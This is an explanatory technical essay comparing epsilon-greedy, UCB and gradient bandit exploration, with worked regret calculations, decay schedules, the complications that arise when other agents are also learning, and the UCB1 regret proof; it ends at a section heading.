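# Gradient Bandit and UCB Algorithms as Alternatives to Epsilon-Greedy Exploration When Other Agents Are Also Learning

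## The bandit problem, and what changes when the other agents learn

In each round of a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward from it. Each arm has a mean reward that the learner does not know and can estimate only by playing the arm. The learner aims to maximize its total reward over many rounds. The name comes from an imagined slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", with more than one lever. In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, Lai and Robbins (1985) considered clinical trials a worthier setting, with several treatments of unknown efficacy and a long sequence of patients.

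In each round, the learner observes only the reward of the arm it played. Playing the arm with the best record so far (exploitation) earns high rewards if the record is right. Trying another arm (exploration) usually yields less reward in that round, but without it a learner whose early results were misleading would never find out. Epsilon-greedy picks an arm at random with a set probability, the exploration rate, and otherwise plays the arm with the best average reward. Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rules add a bonus to each arm's average, which shrinks as the learner tries that arm more often. Gradient bandits keep a numerical preference for each arm, raise it when the arm yields high rewards, and choose arms at random with a higher probability for those with higher preferences.

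Researchers have long asked whether a person or the data should set the amount of exploration. In 1952 the statistician Herbert Robbins proposed a rule for two arms. The learner plays the arm with the better average reward so far, except in a sparse set of rounds reserved in advance for each arm. Under this rule, the average reward converges to the mean of the better arm. Control engineers adopted the scheme as a prototype for a whole class of rules, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Herbert Robbins* (2024). Lai and Robbins recognized that how sparse the reserved rounds should be depends on the arms' means, which the learner doesn't know, so they wanted the data to determine when to explore.

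### Regret and the logarithmic benchmark

Write μᵢ for the mean reward of arm i and μ⋆ for the largest of the means. The gap of arm i is Δᵢ = μ⋆ − μᵢ, the average loss from playing it once in place of the best arm. Regret is the total expected loss over T rounds:

R(T) = T·μ⋆ − E[X₁ + … + X_T] = Σᵢ Δᵢ · E[Nᵢ(T)]

Here Xₜ is the reward in round t and Nᵢ(T) is the number of times the learner plays arm i. The second form writes regret as a weighted count of plays of inferior arms.

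A learner chooses between two arms in each of 10,000 rounds. Arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5; otherwise the reward is 0. Playing B instead of A reduces the expected reward by 0.1, which is B's gap. A learner that always plays A earns 6,000 on average, while one that chooses by tossing a fair coin every round earns 5,500, a regret of 500.

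Zero regret is possible here, since the rule "always play A" achieves it. The same rule loses 0.1 in every round if the two arms trade places. Lai and Robbins therefore considered only rules whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T, whatever the means happen to be. For every such rule they proved that

lim inf R(T) / ln T ≥ Σ Δᵢ / I(μᵢ, μ⋆), summing over the arms with Δᵢ > 0.

In words: a rule that does well on all bandit problems must go on playing each inferior arm, and the number of those plays must grow at least like the logarithm of the number of rounds. The quantity I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For arms that pay 0 or 1 it is

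I(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

and it measures how much evidence one play of an arm with mean p supplies, on average, against the hypothesis that its mean is q.

The logarithm comes from comparing two cases: the actual one, where B has mean 0.5, and a hypothetical one, where B's mean is just above 0.6 and B is the better arm. If the learner stops playing B after m plays, the results that led it to stop could also have occurred in the hypothetical case, with a probability of roughly e^(−m·I), and there it would lose an amount of reward proportional to T. To keep that expected loss small, the probability must fall to about 1/T, which requires m to be about ln T / I.

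For means of 0.5 and 0.6, the divergence is about 0.0204, so the bound gives about 450 plays of B in 10,000 rounds and a regret of about 45. Ten times as many rounds would add only 11 to this regret, while the coin-tosser's would rise from 500 to 5,000. The theorem describes the limit of very large T, so 45 is a reference value for this example rather than a strict minimum. For example, with means of 0.60 and 0.59, the same formula gives a regret of about 443, although a learner that played the worse arm in all 10,000 rounds would lose only 100. Lai and Robbins also used upper confidence bounds to construct rules that attain the theorem's bound. Logarithmic regret is therefore both necessary and achievable when the means are fixed, so it serves as the benchmark.

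### Means that drift for outside reasons

Payoffs often change over time. Demand for a product shifts, or a network route becomes congested. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, allowed the mean of every arm to move in every round and put a cap on the total movement. Since the best arm may now differ from round to round, they compared the learner with an oracle that always plays the arm that is best at the moment. The shortfall against this oracle is the dynamic regret:

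D(T) = E Σₜ [ maxₐ μₜ(a) − μₜ(aₜ) ]

where μₜ(a) is the mean of arm a in round t and aₜ is the arm the learner plays.

Suppose that A and B swap means after round 5,000. Playing A throughout earns 3,000 in the first half and 2,500 in the second, for a total of 5,500. Playing B throughout earns the same total, so a learner that never leaves A has zero regret against the best single arm. The oracle earns 6,000, so the learner's dynamic regret is 500. Besbes and colleagues point out that the difference between the two benchmarks can grow in proportion to T, so a good result against the best single arm may be little evidence of how well a learner keeps up with change.

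Drift of this kind, however fast, does not depend on the learner's choices. The mean of A in round 7,000 is the same whether the learner has spent the previous rounds on A or on B. A reward from A in that round is therefore fair evidence of what any other policy (any other way of choosing arms) would have earned from A at that point.

### Means that depend on other learners

That property fails when the reward also depends on what another agent does. Let u(a, b) be the learner's reward when it plays a and the other agent plays b, and let qₜ(b) be the probability that the other agent plays b in round t. The mean reward of a is then

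μₜ(a) = Σ_b qₜ(b) · u(a, b).

A learner that observes only its own reward faces what looks like an ordinary bandit problem. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) called the repeated game a distributed bandit problem and used the term "independent learner" for an agent that updates its estimates only from its own actions and rewards. An agent may learn this way because it cannot observe the others or because it ignores what it observes. Independent learning remains the simplest method available. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as often surprisingly effective among similar agents that receive frequent rewards, but also as "dangerous" because it does not account for the others' learning.

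*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) notes that if the other agent follows a fixed strategy, even a random one, qₜ stays constant and the single-agent theory applies. If the other agent learns, qₜ changes. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Paper is the best reply to an opponent that always plays Rock, but an opponent that is learning changes its play, and the best reply changes with it.

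This differs from fast drift because qₜ depends on the history of play, including the learner's own choices. Had the learner played Scissors instead of Paper for the last hundred rounds, its opponent would now be playing differently. Its records show only how the other agent behaves towards the policy the learner actually followed. If the learner switched to another arm and stayed with it, the other agent might adapt, making that arm's rewards better or worse than its past average. More data of the same kind would not show which, because the learner never followed that course of play.

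Qian and Wei (2026), in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*, proved that a learner can achieve less against an opponent that reacts to its choices. When rewards are noiseless and follow a timetable fixed in advance, with a known number of changes, one algorithm can attain the best possible regret rates both against the best single arm and against the best arm of each round, but no algorithm can do this against an opponent that reacts. Translated from losses into rewards, their construction has one arm that always yields 1/2 and another that yields 0 except during occasional good spells, when it yields 1. If the good spells are fixed in advance, a learner that finds one can stay and gain enough to make up for the reward it lost while exploring. An opponent that watches the learner can end the spell as soon as the learner finds it.

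### Equilibrium, and two further kinds of regret

The Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, is a game in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. The table lists the row agent's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 0.8 |
| **Defect** | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. In a single round of this game, the only equilibrium is for both agents to defect, because defecting earns 0.8 rather than 0.6 if the other agent cooperates, and 0.2 rather than 0 if it defects. Both would earn more, 0.6 each, if both cooperated, but neither can bring this about alone. Other games have several equilibria. Claus and Boutilier let two independent learners play a game in which both earned 10 if their actions matched and nothing otherwise.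 The learners coordinated quickly, and reached each of the two matching pairs in about half of 100 trials.

Now let the Prisoner's Dilemma run for 10,000 rounds against an opponent that plays tit-for-tat: it cooperates first and afterwards copies the learner's previous action. There are two ways to compare the learner with a fixed action. External regret leaves the opponent's actual moves bₜ in place and changes only the learner's:

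maxₐ Σₜ u(a, bₜ) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ)

Policy regret replaces those moves by bₜ(a), the moves the opponent would have made had the learner played a from the start:

maxₐ Σₜ u(a, bₜ(a)) − Σₜ u(aₜ, bₜ)

Where chance plays a part, both formulas take expected values. When the means are fixed, both come down to ordinary regret, apart from random fluctuation. Against tit-for-tat they rank the learner's options in opposite orders:

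| Learner plays | Total reward | External regret | Dynamic regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 6,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Always defect | 2,000.6 | 0 | 0 | 3,999.4 |

Constant defection earns a third as much as constant cooperation but has no external regret. Dynamic regret has the same problem, because it also takes the opponent's moves as given, and defecting earns more in any single round. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast for two learners in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*. If both learners drive their external regret per round to zero, their average play converges to mutual defection, where each gets 0.2. Two tit-for-tat players get 0.6 each, but their external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

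*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) introduced the term policy regret. The paper objects that external regret uses an impossible benchmark, in which the opponent responds to one sequence of actions while the learner plays another. An algorithm could even have low external regret by provoking the opponent into making every arm equally bad. Policy regret is a better measure, but no bandit algorithm can guarantee that it grows more slowly than T against every opponent. The proof needs only an opponent that makes all arms worthless from then on if the learner's first action is a particular arm. No later exploration can repair that mistake. If the opponent remembers only a limited number of past actions, the learner can play each arm in blocks longer than that memory, and policy regret then grows no faster than about T^(2/3).

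An opponent that permanently punishes the learner for one opening move is a contrived case. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that two agents that each pursue their own reward are easier to deal with, to some extent. If both use algorithms that keep external regret low and whose choices depend little on the most recent rounds, policy regret also stays low. Exp3, a standard randomised bandit algorithm, meets both conditions. However, the theorem's version of policy regret considers changes only to the learner's last m actions, and for Exp3 the guarantee requires m to be small compared with √T, which is 100 in a game of 10,000 rounds. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an opponent that would gradually shift to cooperation over several thousand rounds if the learner cooperated throughout.

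## Epsilon-greedy exploration and why its rate must decay

Epsilon-greedy is the most widely used exploration rule in reinforcement learning, largely because it is simple. The user supplies an exploration rate ε between 0 and 1. For each of its K arms, the learner tracks how often it has played the arm and the average reward it received.

1. Play every arm once, so that each has an average.
2. In each later round, draw a random number between 0 and 1.
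3. If the number is below ε, pick one of the K arms with equal probability.
4. Otherwise make the greedy choice: play the arm with the highest average, breaking ties at random.
5. Add 1 to the count N of the arm just played, and move its average by (reward − average)/N.

The random pick in step 3 is made from all the arms, including the one that currently looks best. With two arms and ε = 0.1, the learner explores in 10% of rounds but plays the apparently worse arm in only 5%.

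### The cost of a constant rate

In the earlier two-arm example, A has a mean of 0.6 and B has a mean of 0.5. Even if the learner already ranks A first, with ε fixed at 0.1 it still plays B in one round out of 20 and loses 0.1 each time. That is 0.005 a round, or 50 over 10,000 rounds. The loss per round never falls, however much evidence the learner gathers, so regret grows in proportion to T.

The figure of 50 leaves out wrong greedy choices, which can last a while when the rate is fixed. If a few early rewards put B ahead, the learner tries A in only one round out of 20 and needs about 1,000 rounds to collect 50 rewards from it. Lowering the rate to ε = 0.01 cuts the steady loss to 0.0005 a round, but collecting 50 rewards from A would then take about 10,000 rounds.

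Setting ε to zero removes the steady loss but makes some mistakes permanent. Suppose A yields 0 on its first play and B yields 1, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A's average is then 0 and B's average will always stay above 0, so a greedy learner plays B forever. This unlucky start adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the expected loss per round, or 200 over 10,000 rounds, which is four times the steady loss from exploring at ε = 0.1. Regret grows linearly at both settings, so the obvious remedy is to explore a lot at first and less later.

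### A rate that falls as 1/t

How fast should the rate fall? Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave a schedule with a proof:

εₜ = min(1, cK / (d²t))

Here c is a positive constant and d is a number between 0 and 1 that must not exceed the smallest gap. The learner chooses entirely at random for the first cK/d² rounds, and after that its exploration rate falls in proportion to 1/t.

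For rewards between 0 and 1 and large enough c (they mention values above 5), they proved that the probability of playing a given inferior arm in round t is at most c/(d²t), plus terms that vanish faster than 1/t. Summed over T rounds, this gives an upper bound of roughly (c/d²) ln T plays of each inferior arm. Regret therefore grows logarithmically, the same order as Lai and Robbins's lower bound.

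The 1/t rate works because it still samples every arm often enough to rank the arms reliably. By round t, random choices alone have given each arm a number of rewards that grows like (c/d²) ln t. The probability that averages over m rewards put two arms in the wrong order shrinks exponentially in m, so when m is proportional to ln t, it shrinks as a power of t. If c is large enough, this probability falls faster than 1/t. Deliberate exploration is then the main source of loss, and the loss it causes per round falls in proportion to 1/t.

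In the running example, c = 5 and d = 0.1 give cK/d² = 1,000, so the learner chooses at random for the first 1,000 rounds and loses 50. From there to round 10,000 it explores at the rate 1000/t and loses another 50 × ln 10, or about 115. The total loss is about 165, more than three times the steady loss at the fixed rate. This total leaves out wrong greedy choices, but they matter little here because after 1,000 random rounds each arm has about 500 plays, and the chance that B's average is ahead is below 0.1%.

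| Rounds | Fixed ε = 0.1 | Schedule with c = 5, d = 0.1 | Lai–Robbins formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 165 | 45 |
| 49,000 | 245 | 245 | 53 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 280 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 395 | 68 |

The schedule overtakes the fixed rate only near round 49,000, or somewhat earlier if we count the fixed rate's slow recovery from a bad start. Even then, each tenfold increase in rounds adds about 115 to the schedule's loss, roughly ten times the 11 that the lower bound requires. A logarithmic guarantee describes long-run behavior. At round 10,000 of this example, the theorem's full bound on the probability of playing B is still slightly above 1, so it does not limit that probability.

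Choosing d is the larger difficulty, because it must be a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the next best, and nobody knows the arms' means in advance. With a cautious choice of d = 0.01, the random phase lasts 100,000 rounds. Over the first 10,000, the learner does no better than tossing a coin, and its regret is 500. With d = 0.5, the random phase ends after 40 rounds. At that point B's average is higher than A's about one time in four, and a learner that starts with B ahead collects only about 64 random plays of A by round 1,000.

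Auer and colleagues found the same sensitivity in simulations, even though they set d to the true gap. They ran epsilon-greedy for 100,000 rounds on seven problems with two or ten arms, and no value of c worked reasonably well on all of them. Epsilon-greedy was nearly always the best of the rules they compared when c was tuned separately for each problem, but its performance deteriorated quickly when c was badly tuned. Even when tuned, it did less well on two of the ten-armed problems, because it explores all arms equally and keeps trying those that the data have already shown to be poor.

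### Greedy in the limit with infinite exploration

Many schedules in use have no regret bound. A weaker requirement is that the learner ends up playing the best arm. In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) called a rule "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" if the learner tries every action infinitely often and its choices become purely greedy in the limit. They proved that SARSA(0), a standard learning algorithm for problems with many situations, converges to the best policy under any such rule, given some technical conditions. A bandit is the special case with a single situation.

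For epsilon-greedy, the conditions require that the rate εₜ tend to zero and that the sum ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + … be infinite. The second requirement comes from the Borel–Cantelli lemma. In round t the learner picks arm B at random with probability εₜ/K. If these probabilities add up to infinity, then with probability 1 the learner picks B infinitely often. If the sum is finite, then with probability 1 the random picks eventually stop.

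A rate of c/t passes, since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows like ln t and has no limit. A constant rate fails because it never becomes greedy. Geometric decay, one of the most common choices in practice, fails for the opposite reason. It multiplies the rate by a constant factor β < 1 in every round, so that εₜ = βᵗ, and the sum is finite:

β + β² + β³ + … = β / (1 − β)

For β = 0.99 this comes to 99, so over an unlimited number of rounds the learner makes 99 random choices on average, about 50 for each arm and nearly all of them early. After round 1,000, the chance that it ever explores again is below half a percent. The average of 50 rewards from A falls below 0.5, the mean of B, about 6% of the time. A learner that has settled on B after such a run has almost no way to discover its error. Because a permanent mistake has positive probability, expected regret eventually grows linearly, as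 with ε = 0, but with a smaller slope.

This failure concerns behavior in the limit, which may matter only long after the run ends. With β = 0.9999, the expected number of random choices is 9,999, enough to tell A from B. Passing the test also guarantees little over a finite run. Singh and colleagues showed that εₜ = c/t passes for any c between 0 and 1, but a learner using it makes fewer than ten random choices on average in its first 10,000 rounds. The schedule in the running example uses 1,000 in place of c. The condition identifies which rules can recover from any mistake, but not how long recovery takes.

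### The best schedule depends on the task

Theory leaves the constants open, so users choose schedules by trial. *DQN Performance with Epsilon Greedy Policies and Prioritized Experience Replay* (Perkins, Escobar and Green, 2025) compared five types on CartPole, a standard test in which the learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The learner was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. Among geometric schedules, β = 0.9999 earned the most reward. With larger values, the learner acted at random for too long, and with smaller ones it stopped improving early and settled on a poor policy. Inverse decay, roughly 1/t, had the highest average reward of the five types. Geometric decay multiplied by a sine wave, which makes the rate repeatedly rise and fall, also did better than linear or logarithmic decay.

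Inverse decay is the only one of the five types with an infinite sum, but the evidence for its success is too thin to support the theory. Results differed substantially from run to run, and inverse decay went from best to very poor when the researchers made the network train more often on the experiences it had predicted worst. They concluded that the best schedule and its settings are "highly task-dependent". A single task can't establish this, but their experiment does show that the choice depends on the rest of the learning algorithm.

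*Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (Iradukunda, Élégbédé and Gaba, 2026) compares four decay schedules on tasks of two sizes. A DQN set the transmission power of one base station for three or five users, with four power levels per user, which gives 64 or 1,024 possible actions. Channel conditions were redrawn each round regardless of what the learner did, so the problem was in effect a bandit with side information. The exploration rate fell linearly from 1 to 0.05 over 90, 95, 98 or 99% of training. With 64 actions, all four schedules ended at a reward of 195 to 196. With 1,024 actions, the final rewards ranged from 278 to 304, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002), and the slowest decay did best.

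These data don't follow a clean pattern, though it is plausible that a learner with more actions needs to explore for longer. The fastest decay came second, ahead of both intermediate ones, and results varied more among runs with the same schedule (standard deviations of 54 to 62) than between schedules. A smaller test in *ICR-RL* (2025), which introduced a method that learns from a store of its own successful episodes, also suggests that the schedule needs tuning. Among decay factors from 0.8 to 0.999, 0.99 was the most stable, and a starting rate of 0.7 did better than 0.5 or 0.95.

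### Several learners at once

All of these schedules assume that what the learner finds out early stays true. Singh and colleagues noted that, in the single-agent case, a learner whose exploration fades adapts more and more slowly, while one that keeps exploring stays adaptive but never settles on the best actions. When other agents are also learning, slow adaptation is a serious handicap because a neglected action can become the best one at any time.

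Suppose another agent changes its play at round 100,000 and B becomes the better arm. A learner with ε fixed at 0.1 tries B once every 20 rounds on average, so it collects 100 new rewards from B in about 2,000 rounds. Under the schedule 1000/t, ε has fallen to 0.01 by round 100,000 and keeps falling, so collecting 100 rewards takes about 22,000 rounds. With geometric decay at β = 0.99, the learner will practically never collect them. The new rewards must also outweigh the old ones in B's average, which is a separate problem of forgetting.

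One compromise is to let ε decay but reset it to a high value whenever the learner appears to be stuck with a poor policy, as Wang and Vinel (2020) proposed in *Reannealing of Decaying Exploration Based On Heuristic Measure in Deep Q-Network*. They argued that a finite number of resets preserves the logarithmic guarantee, and that timing the resets is the harder problem. When other agents are also learning, the number of resets may have no limit, since each agent's change of policy can give the others reason to explore again.

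Keeping the rate constant avoids the timing problem but disrupts the other agents' learning. If n agents each explore with probability ε, the probability that at least one of them explores in a given round is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat call this probability the global exploration in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*. For ε = 0.1, it is 19% with two agents, 41% with five and 65% with ten. When its reward drops, an independent learner cannot tell whether another agent changed its policy, another agent made a single random choice, or the drop had some other cause. If it reacts too quickly to a random choice, its own change of play disturbs the other agents.

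This noise can also bias a learner's estimates, as in a game that Claus and Boutilier devised, where both agents always receive the same payoff:

| | Other plays a | Other plays b | Other plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Play b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Play c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both agents to play a. Matignon and colleagues calculated, however, that against a partner choosing at random, the row agent earns an average of −6.33 from a, −5.67 from b and 1.67 from c. The column agent also does best with c. Two learners that begin with a long phase of pure exploration, as the 1/t schedule prescribes, would therefore both end up preferring c and earn 5 each instead of 11. Each would have measured its actions accurately, but against a partner that was exploring and would soon stop.

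Reducing exploration over time can help agents coordinate because their choices become less noisy, but the outcome depends on how fast exploration is reduced. Matignon and colleagues tested this in a game in which two agents each choose among three actions. The agents earn 10 if they match on either of the first two actions, lose 100 if one picks the first and the other picks the second, and earn 2 if both pick the third. Instead of epsilon-greedy, they used a softmax rule, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value divided by a "temperature". A high temperature makes the choice nearly random. The temperature started at 5,000 and was multiplied by a constant factor in each of 3,000 rounds. With a factor of 0.9, none of 1,000 trials ended with the agents on a best pair of actions. The share rose to 62% at 0.99 and 97% at 0.997, then fell to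 73% at 0.998. Raising the factor by just 0.001 therefore eliminated almost a quarter of the successes, and an agent that doesn't know the game can't pick the right value in advance.

A constant rate can also work. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) proves a result for independent learners that explore with a constant probability, hold their policies fixed for long stretches and sometimes keep an old policy even when another looks better. Their play reaches a Nash equilibrium with high probability in games where, from any starting point, some sequence of best replies by one agent at a time leads to an equilibrium. The exploration probability must be small enough that it hardly affects the other agents' estimates. Its upper limit depends on the smallest non-zero difference in value between two actions, the same unknown gap that was a problem for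 the 1/t schedule.

Another approach removes the noise from the reward. In *CLEANing the Reward*, HolmesParker, Taylor and colleagues designed rewards that let an agent estimate what it would have earned with a different action. Agents with these rewards did better in two test problems than agents with conventional ones. But someone has to construct these rewards, and an agent that sees only its own payoffs doesn't have them.

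Without that help, agents can limit the noise only if each explores less as their number grows. In one simulation by Matignon and colleagues, 270 small actuators, each with its own learner and five possible actions, had to push an object across a surface. Each explored with a probability of only 0.0005. At least one actuator was still exploring in about 13% of time steps, but each actuator randomly tried a given action only once in 10,000 steps.

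## How upper confidence bounds choose what to explore

A UCB learner estimates the highest mean reward that is plausible for each arm given the rewards so far, then plays the arm with the highest estimate. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this an "optimistic, yet statistically plausible" view of the arms. An arm's estimate can be high because the arm has given high rewards or because the learner knows little about it, and either is a reason to play it. Epsilon-greedy, by contrast, explores without regard to how much the learner knows about each arm.

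Lai and Robbins used upper confidence bounds that were hard to compute because they depended on the whole sequence of rewards from an arm. Lai published the first UCB index policy in 1987, according to *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). Most people now use "UCB" to mean UCB1, which Auer and colleagues introduced in the same paper as the 1/t schedule for epsilon-greedy. UCB1 requires only the number of pulls and the average reward for each arm.

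### The UCB1 index

UCB1 plays every arm once. After that, it always plays the arm with the highest index:

index = average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds played so far and n is the number of times the learner has played this arm. The second term is the bonus, and it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from the true mean. If an arm's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and have mean μ, then for the average of n rewards

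P(average ≤ μ − c) ≤ e^(−2nc²)

and the same limit applies to an average that is too high by c. The designer chooses how small this probability should be and solves for c. For UCB1 the choice is t^(−4). Setting e^(−2nc²) = t^(−4) gives 2nc² = 4 ln t, so c = √(2 ln t / n).

The fourth power makes the failure probability very small, less than one in a billion at round 200. The proof needs this margin because n is random. By round t, each of two arms may have been played anywhere from once to nearly t times, so there are up to t² combinations to cover. Multiplying t^(−4) by t² leaves t^(−2), which has a finite sum over all rounds.

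Because n is under a square root, the learner must play an arm four times as often to halve its bonus. The ln t in the numerator slowly raises the bonus of an arm while it goes unplayed, so UCB1 never stops trying any arm for good. Between rounds 200 and 10,000, this raises the bonus by only 32%.

Suppose that after 200 rounds the learner has played arm A 190 times and arm B 10 times, which is about the split that epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 would produce. Suppose also that each arm's average observed reward equals its true mean.

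| | Plays | Average | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arm A** | 190 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| **Arm B** | 10 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 1.53 |

UCB1 plays B, the arm with the lower average. If neither average changed, it would keep playing B for about 85 rounds before the two indices were equal, so a learner that had followed UCB1 from the start would be unlikely to have such a lopsided record. B's index is also higher than 1, the largest possible reward, so after ten plays the bonus is too large to rule out any possible mean above B's average.

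### The regret guarantee and its proof

For any number of arms with rewards between 0 and 1, and after any number of rounds T, Auer and colleagues proved that the regret of UCB1 satisfies

R(T) ≤ 8 Σ (ln T) / Δᵢ + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δᵢ

where both sums run over the arms with Δᵢ > 0. The first term grows logarithmically, as in the Lai–Robbins bound. The second does not grow at all.

The proof counts plays of an inferior arm. Say that the learner plays B in some round although A is better. Then B's index was at least as high as A's, which can happen only if at least one of these conditions holds:

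1. A's average is below A's mean by at least A's bonus.
2. B's average is above B's mean by at least B's bonus.
3. B's bonus is more than half the gap.

If none of them holds, A's index is above 0.6, because its bonus is larger than any shortfall in its average. B's index is below 0.5 plus twice its bonus, which is at most 0.6, so the learner would have played A.

The third condition stops holding once B has been played 8 ln T / Δ² times, because √(2 ln T / n) has then shrunk to Δ/2. The first two conditions are failures of the confidence interval, which are rare by Hoeffding's inequality. Summed over all rounds and all combinations of counts, they add at most π²/3, or about 3.3, plays. Rounding 8 ln T / Δ² up to a whole number adds at most one more. The learner therefore plays a bad arm only while that arm's interval is still wide or after an interval has failed.

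### Why the guarantee overstates the loss

In the running example, with a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the first term is 8 × 9.21 / 0.1, or about 737, and the second adds 0.4. A learner that always played B would lose 1,000, and one that tossed a coin each round would lose 500. The guarantee therefore allows a larger loss than coin-tossing until about round 15,400.

UCB1 itself does much better than this. The proof has to cover the case in which B's average sits at the very top of its interval, so it waits until B's bonus is down to half the gap. In a typical run both averages are close to the means, and the learner loses interest in B much sooner. Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, turned this observation into a formula. Put the true means in place of the averages and find the numbers of plays at which all the indices are equal. For two arms that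 add up to T plays,

√(2 ln T / n_B) − √(2 ln T / n_A) = Δ

They proved that for normally distributed rewards the actual numbers of plays approach this solution as T grows, and their simulations over 3,000 rounds matched it closely. Rewards of 0 or 1 are not normally distributed, but their averages over hundreds of plays nearly are. For the running example, the formula gives 877 plays of B and a regret of about 88.

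| Rounds | UCB1 guarantee | UCB1, from the formula | Epsilon-greedy, c = 5, d = 0.1 | Lai–Robbins formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 737 | 88 | 165 | 45 |
| 100,000 | 921 | 173 | 280 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,106 | 249 | 395 | 68 |

UCB1 loses less than the epsilon-greedy schedule at every horizon in the table, even though only the schedule is given the true gap. If we ignore its wrong greedy choices, a fixed rate of 0.1 loses 50 over 10,000 rounds, which is less than either.

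When the gap is very small, the guarantee is too loose to be useful. With means of 0.60 and 0.59, it allows a regret of 7,368 over 10,000 rounds, although even a learner that always chose the worse arm would lose only 100. The formula of Han and colleagues puts the actual regret at about 42, not much better than the 50 expected from choosing at random. UCB1 has not distinguished the two arms by then, but each choice of the worse arm reduces the expected reward by only 0.01.

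### What UCB1 removes

UCB1 has no exploration rate or schedule. It doesn't need the lower bound on the gap that the 1/t schedule requires, or to know how long the run will last. Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence (2015) note in *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* that UCB1 has no separate exploratory moves, because it uses the same index to make every choice.

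UCB also explores more among arms that are hard to distinguish from the best one. The number of times it plays an inferior arm is roughly proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between that arm's mean reward and the best arm's. In the long run, an arm with a gap of 0.3 therefore gets about a ninth as many plays as one with a gap of 0.1, whereas epsilon-greedy explores both equally.

### The width of the bonus is still a choice

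The 2 under the square root came from the proof, and a sharper proof allows a smaller number. In *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond*, Garivier and Cappé (2011) showed that a bonus of √((ln t + 3 ln ln t) / (2n)), which approaches half the original width as t grows, still guarantees logarithmic regret. The leading term falls from 8 ln T / Δ² plays to ln T / (2Δ²), a sixteenth as many. In the running example that is about 460 plays of B, close to the 450 given by the Lai–Robbins formula. They recommend dropping the ln ln t term in practice, although their theorem requires it.

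Other versions use the data to set the width of the confidence interval. UCB1-Tuned, also by Auer and colleagues, gives a smaller bonus to arms whose rewards vary little. It beat UCB1 in essentially all of their experiments, and in most cases it matched epsilon-greedy with a well-chosen c. They could not prove a regret bound for it.

Tests can easily miss the danger of a narrow bonus. If A has a bad start, its index may drop below B's, and a small bonus takes a very long time to raise it again. Such runs are rare but lose a great deal of reward. Han and colleagues show that with a narrow enough bonus, the loss in a typical run grows far more slowly than ln T. The Lai–Robbins theorem rules out such slow growth for the average loss, so a few runs with very large losses must raise the average. Garivier and Cappé found that 1,000 simulations of a two-armed problem were too few to be reliable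 and made the riskier rules, especially UCB1-Tuned, look better than they were, so they used 50,000. Anyone who tunes the width on only a few runs will probably make it too small.

Still, practitioners have reason to tune the width of the bonus, and they do. Sharma and Suggala (2025), in *Offline-to-online hyperparameter transfer for stochastic bandits*, give an extreme case in which the rewards of two arms fall in ranges that never overlap, so one play of each reveals the better arm and the best bonus is zero. They also prove that when rewards are normally distributed with unknown variance, no automatic method of choosing the width can match the best width on every problem, even in the long run. Their solution is to learn the width from records of similar problems, which requires having such records and expecting the next problem to resemble them.

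*Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) tested a related rule, whose bonus is a width c times the learner's uncertainty about an arm, and found that a poor choice of c increased regret moderately. Over 200 rounds with four arms, in three settings, the conventional c = 2 produced 14 to 33% more regret than the best value tried, and c = 3 produced 44 to 74% more. A value of 1 was best in two settings and within the margin of error of the best in the third. Regret is therefore less sensitive to the width than to the c of the epsilon-greedy schedule.

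### The reward range must be known

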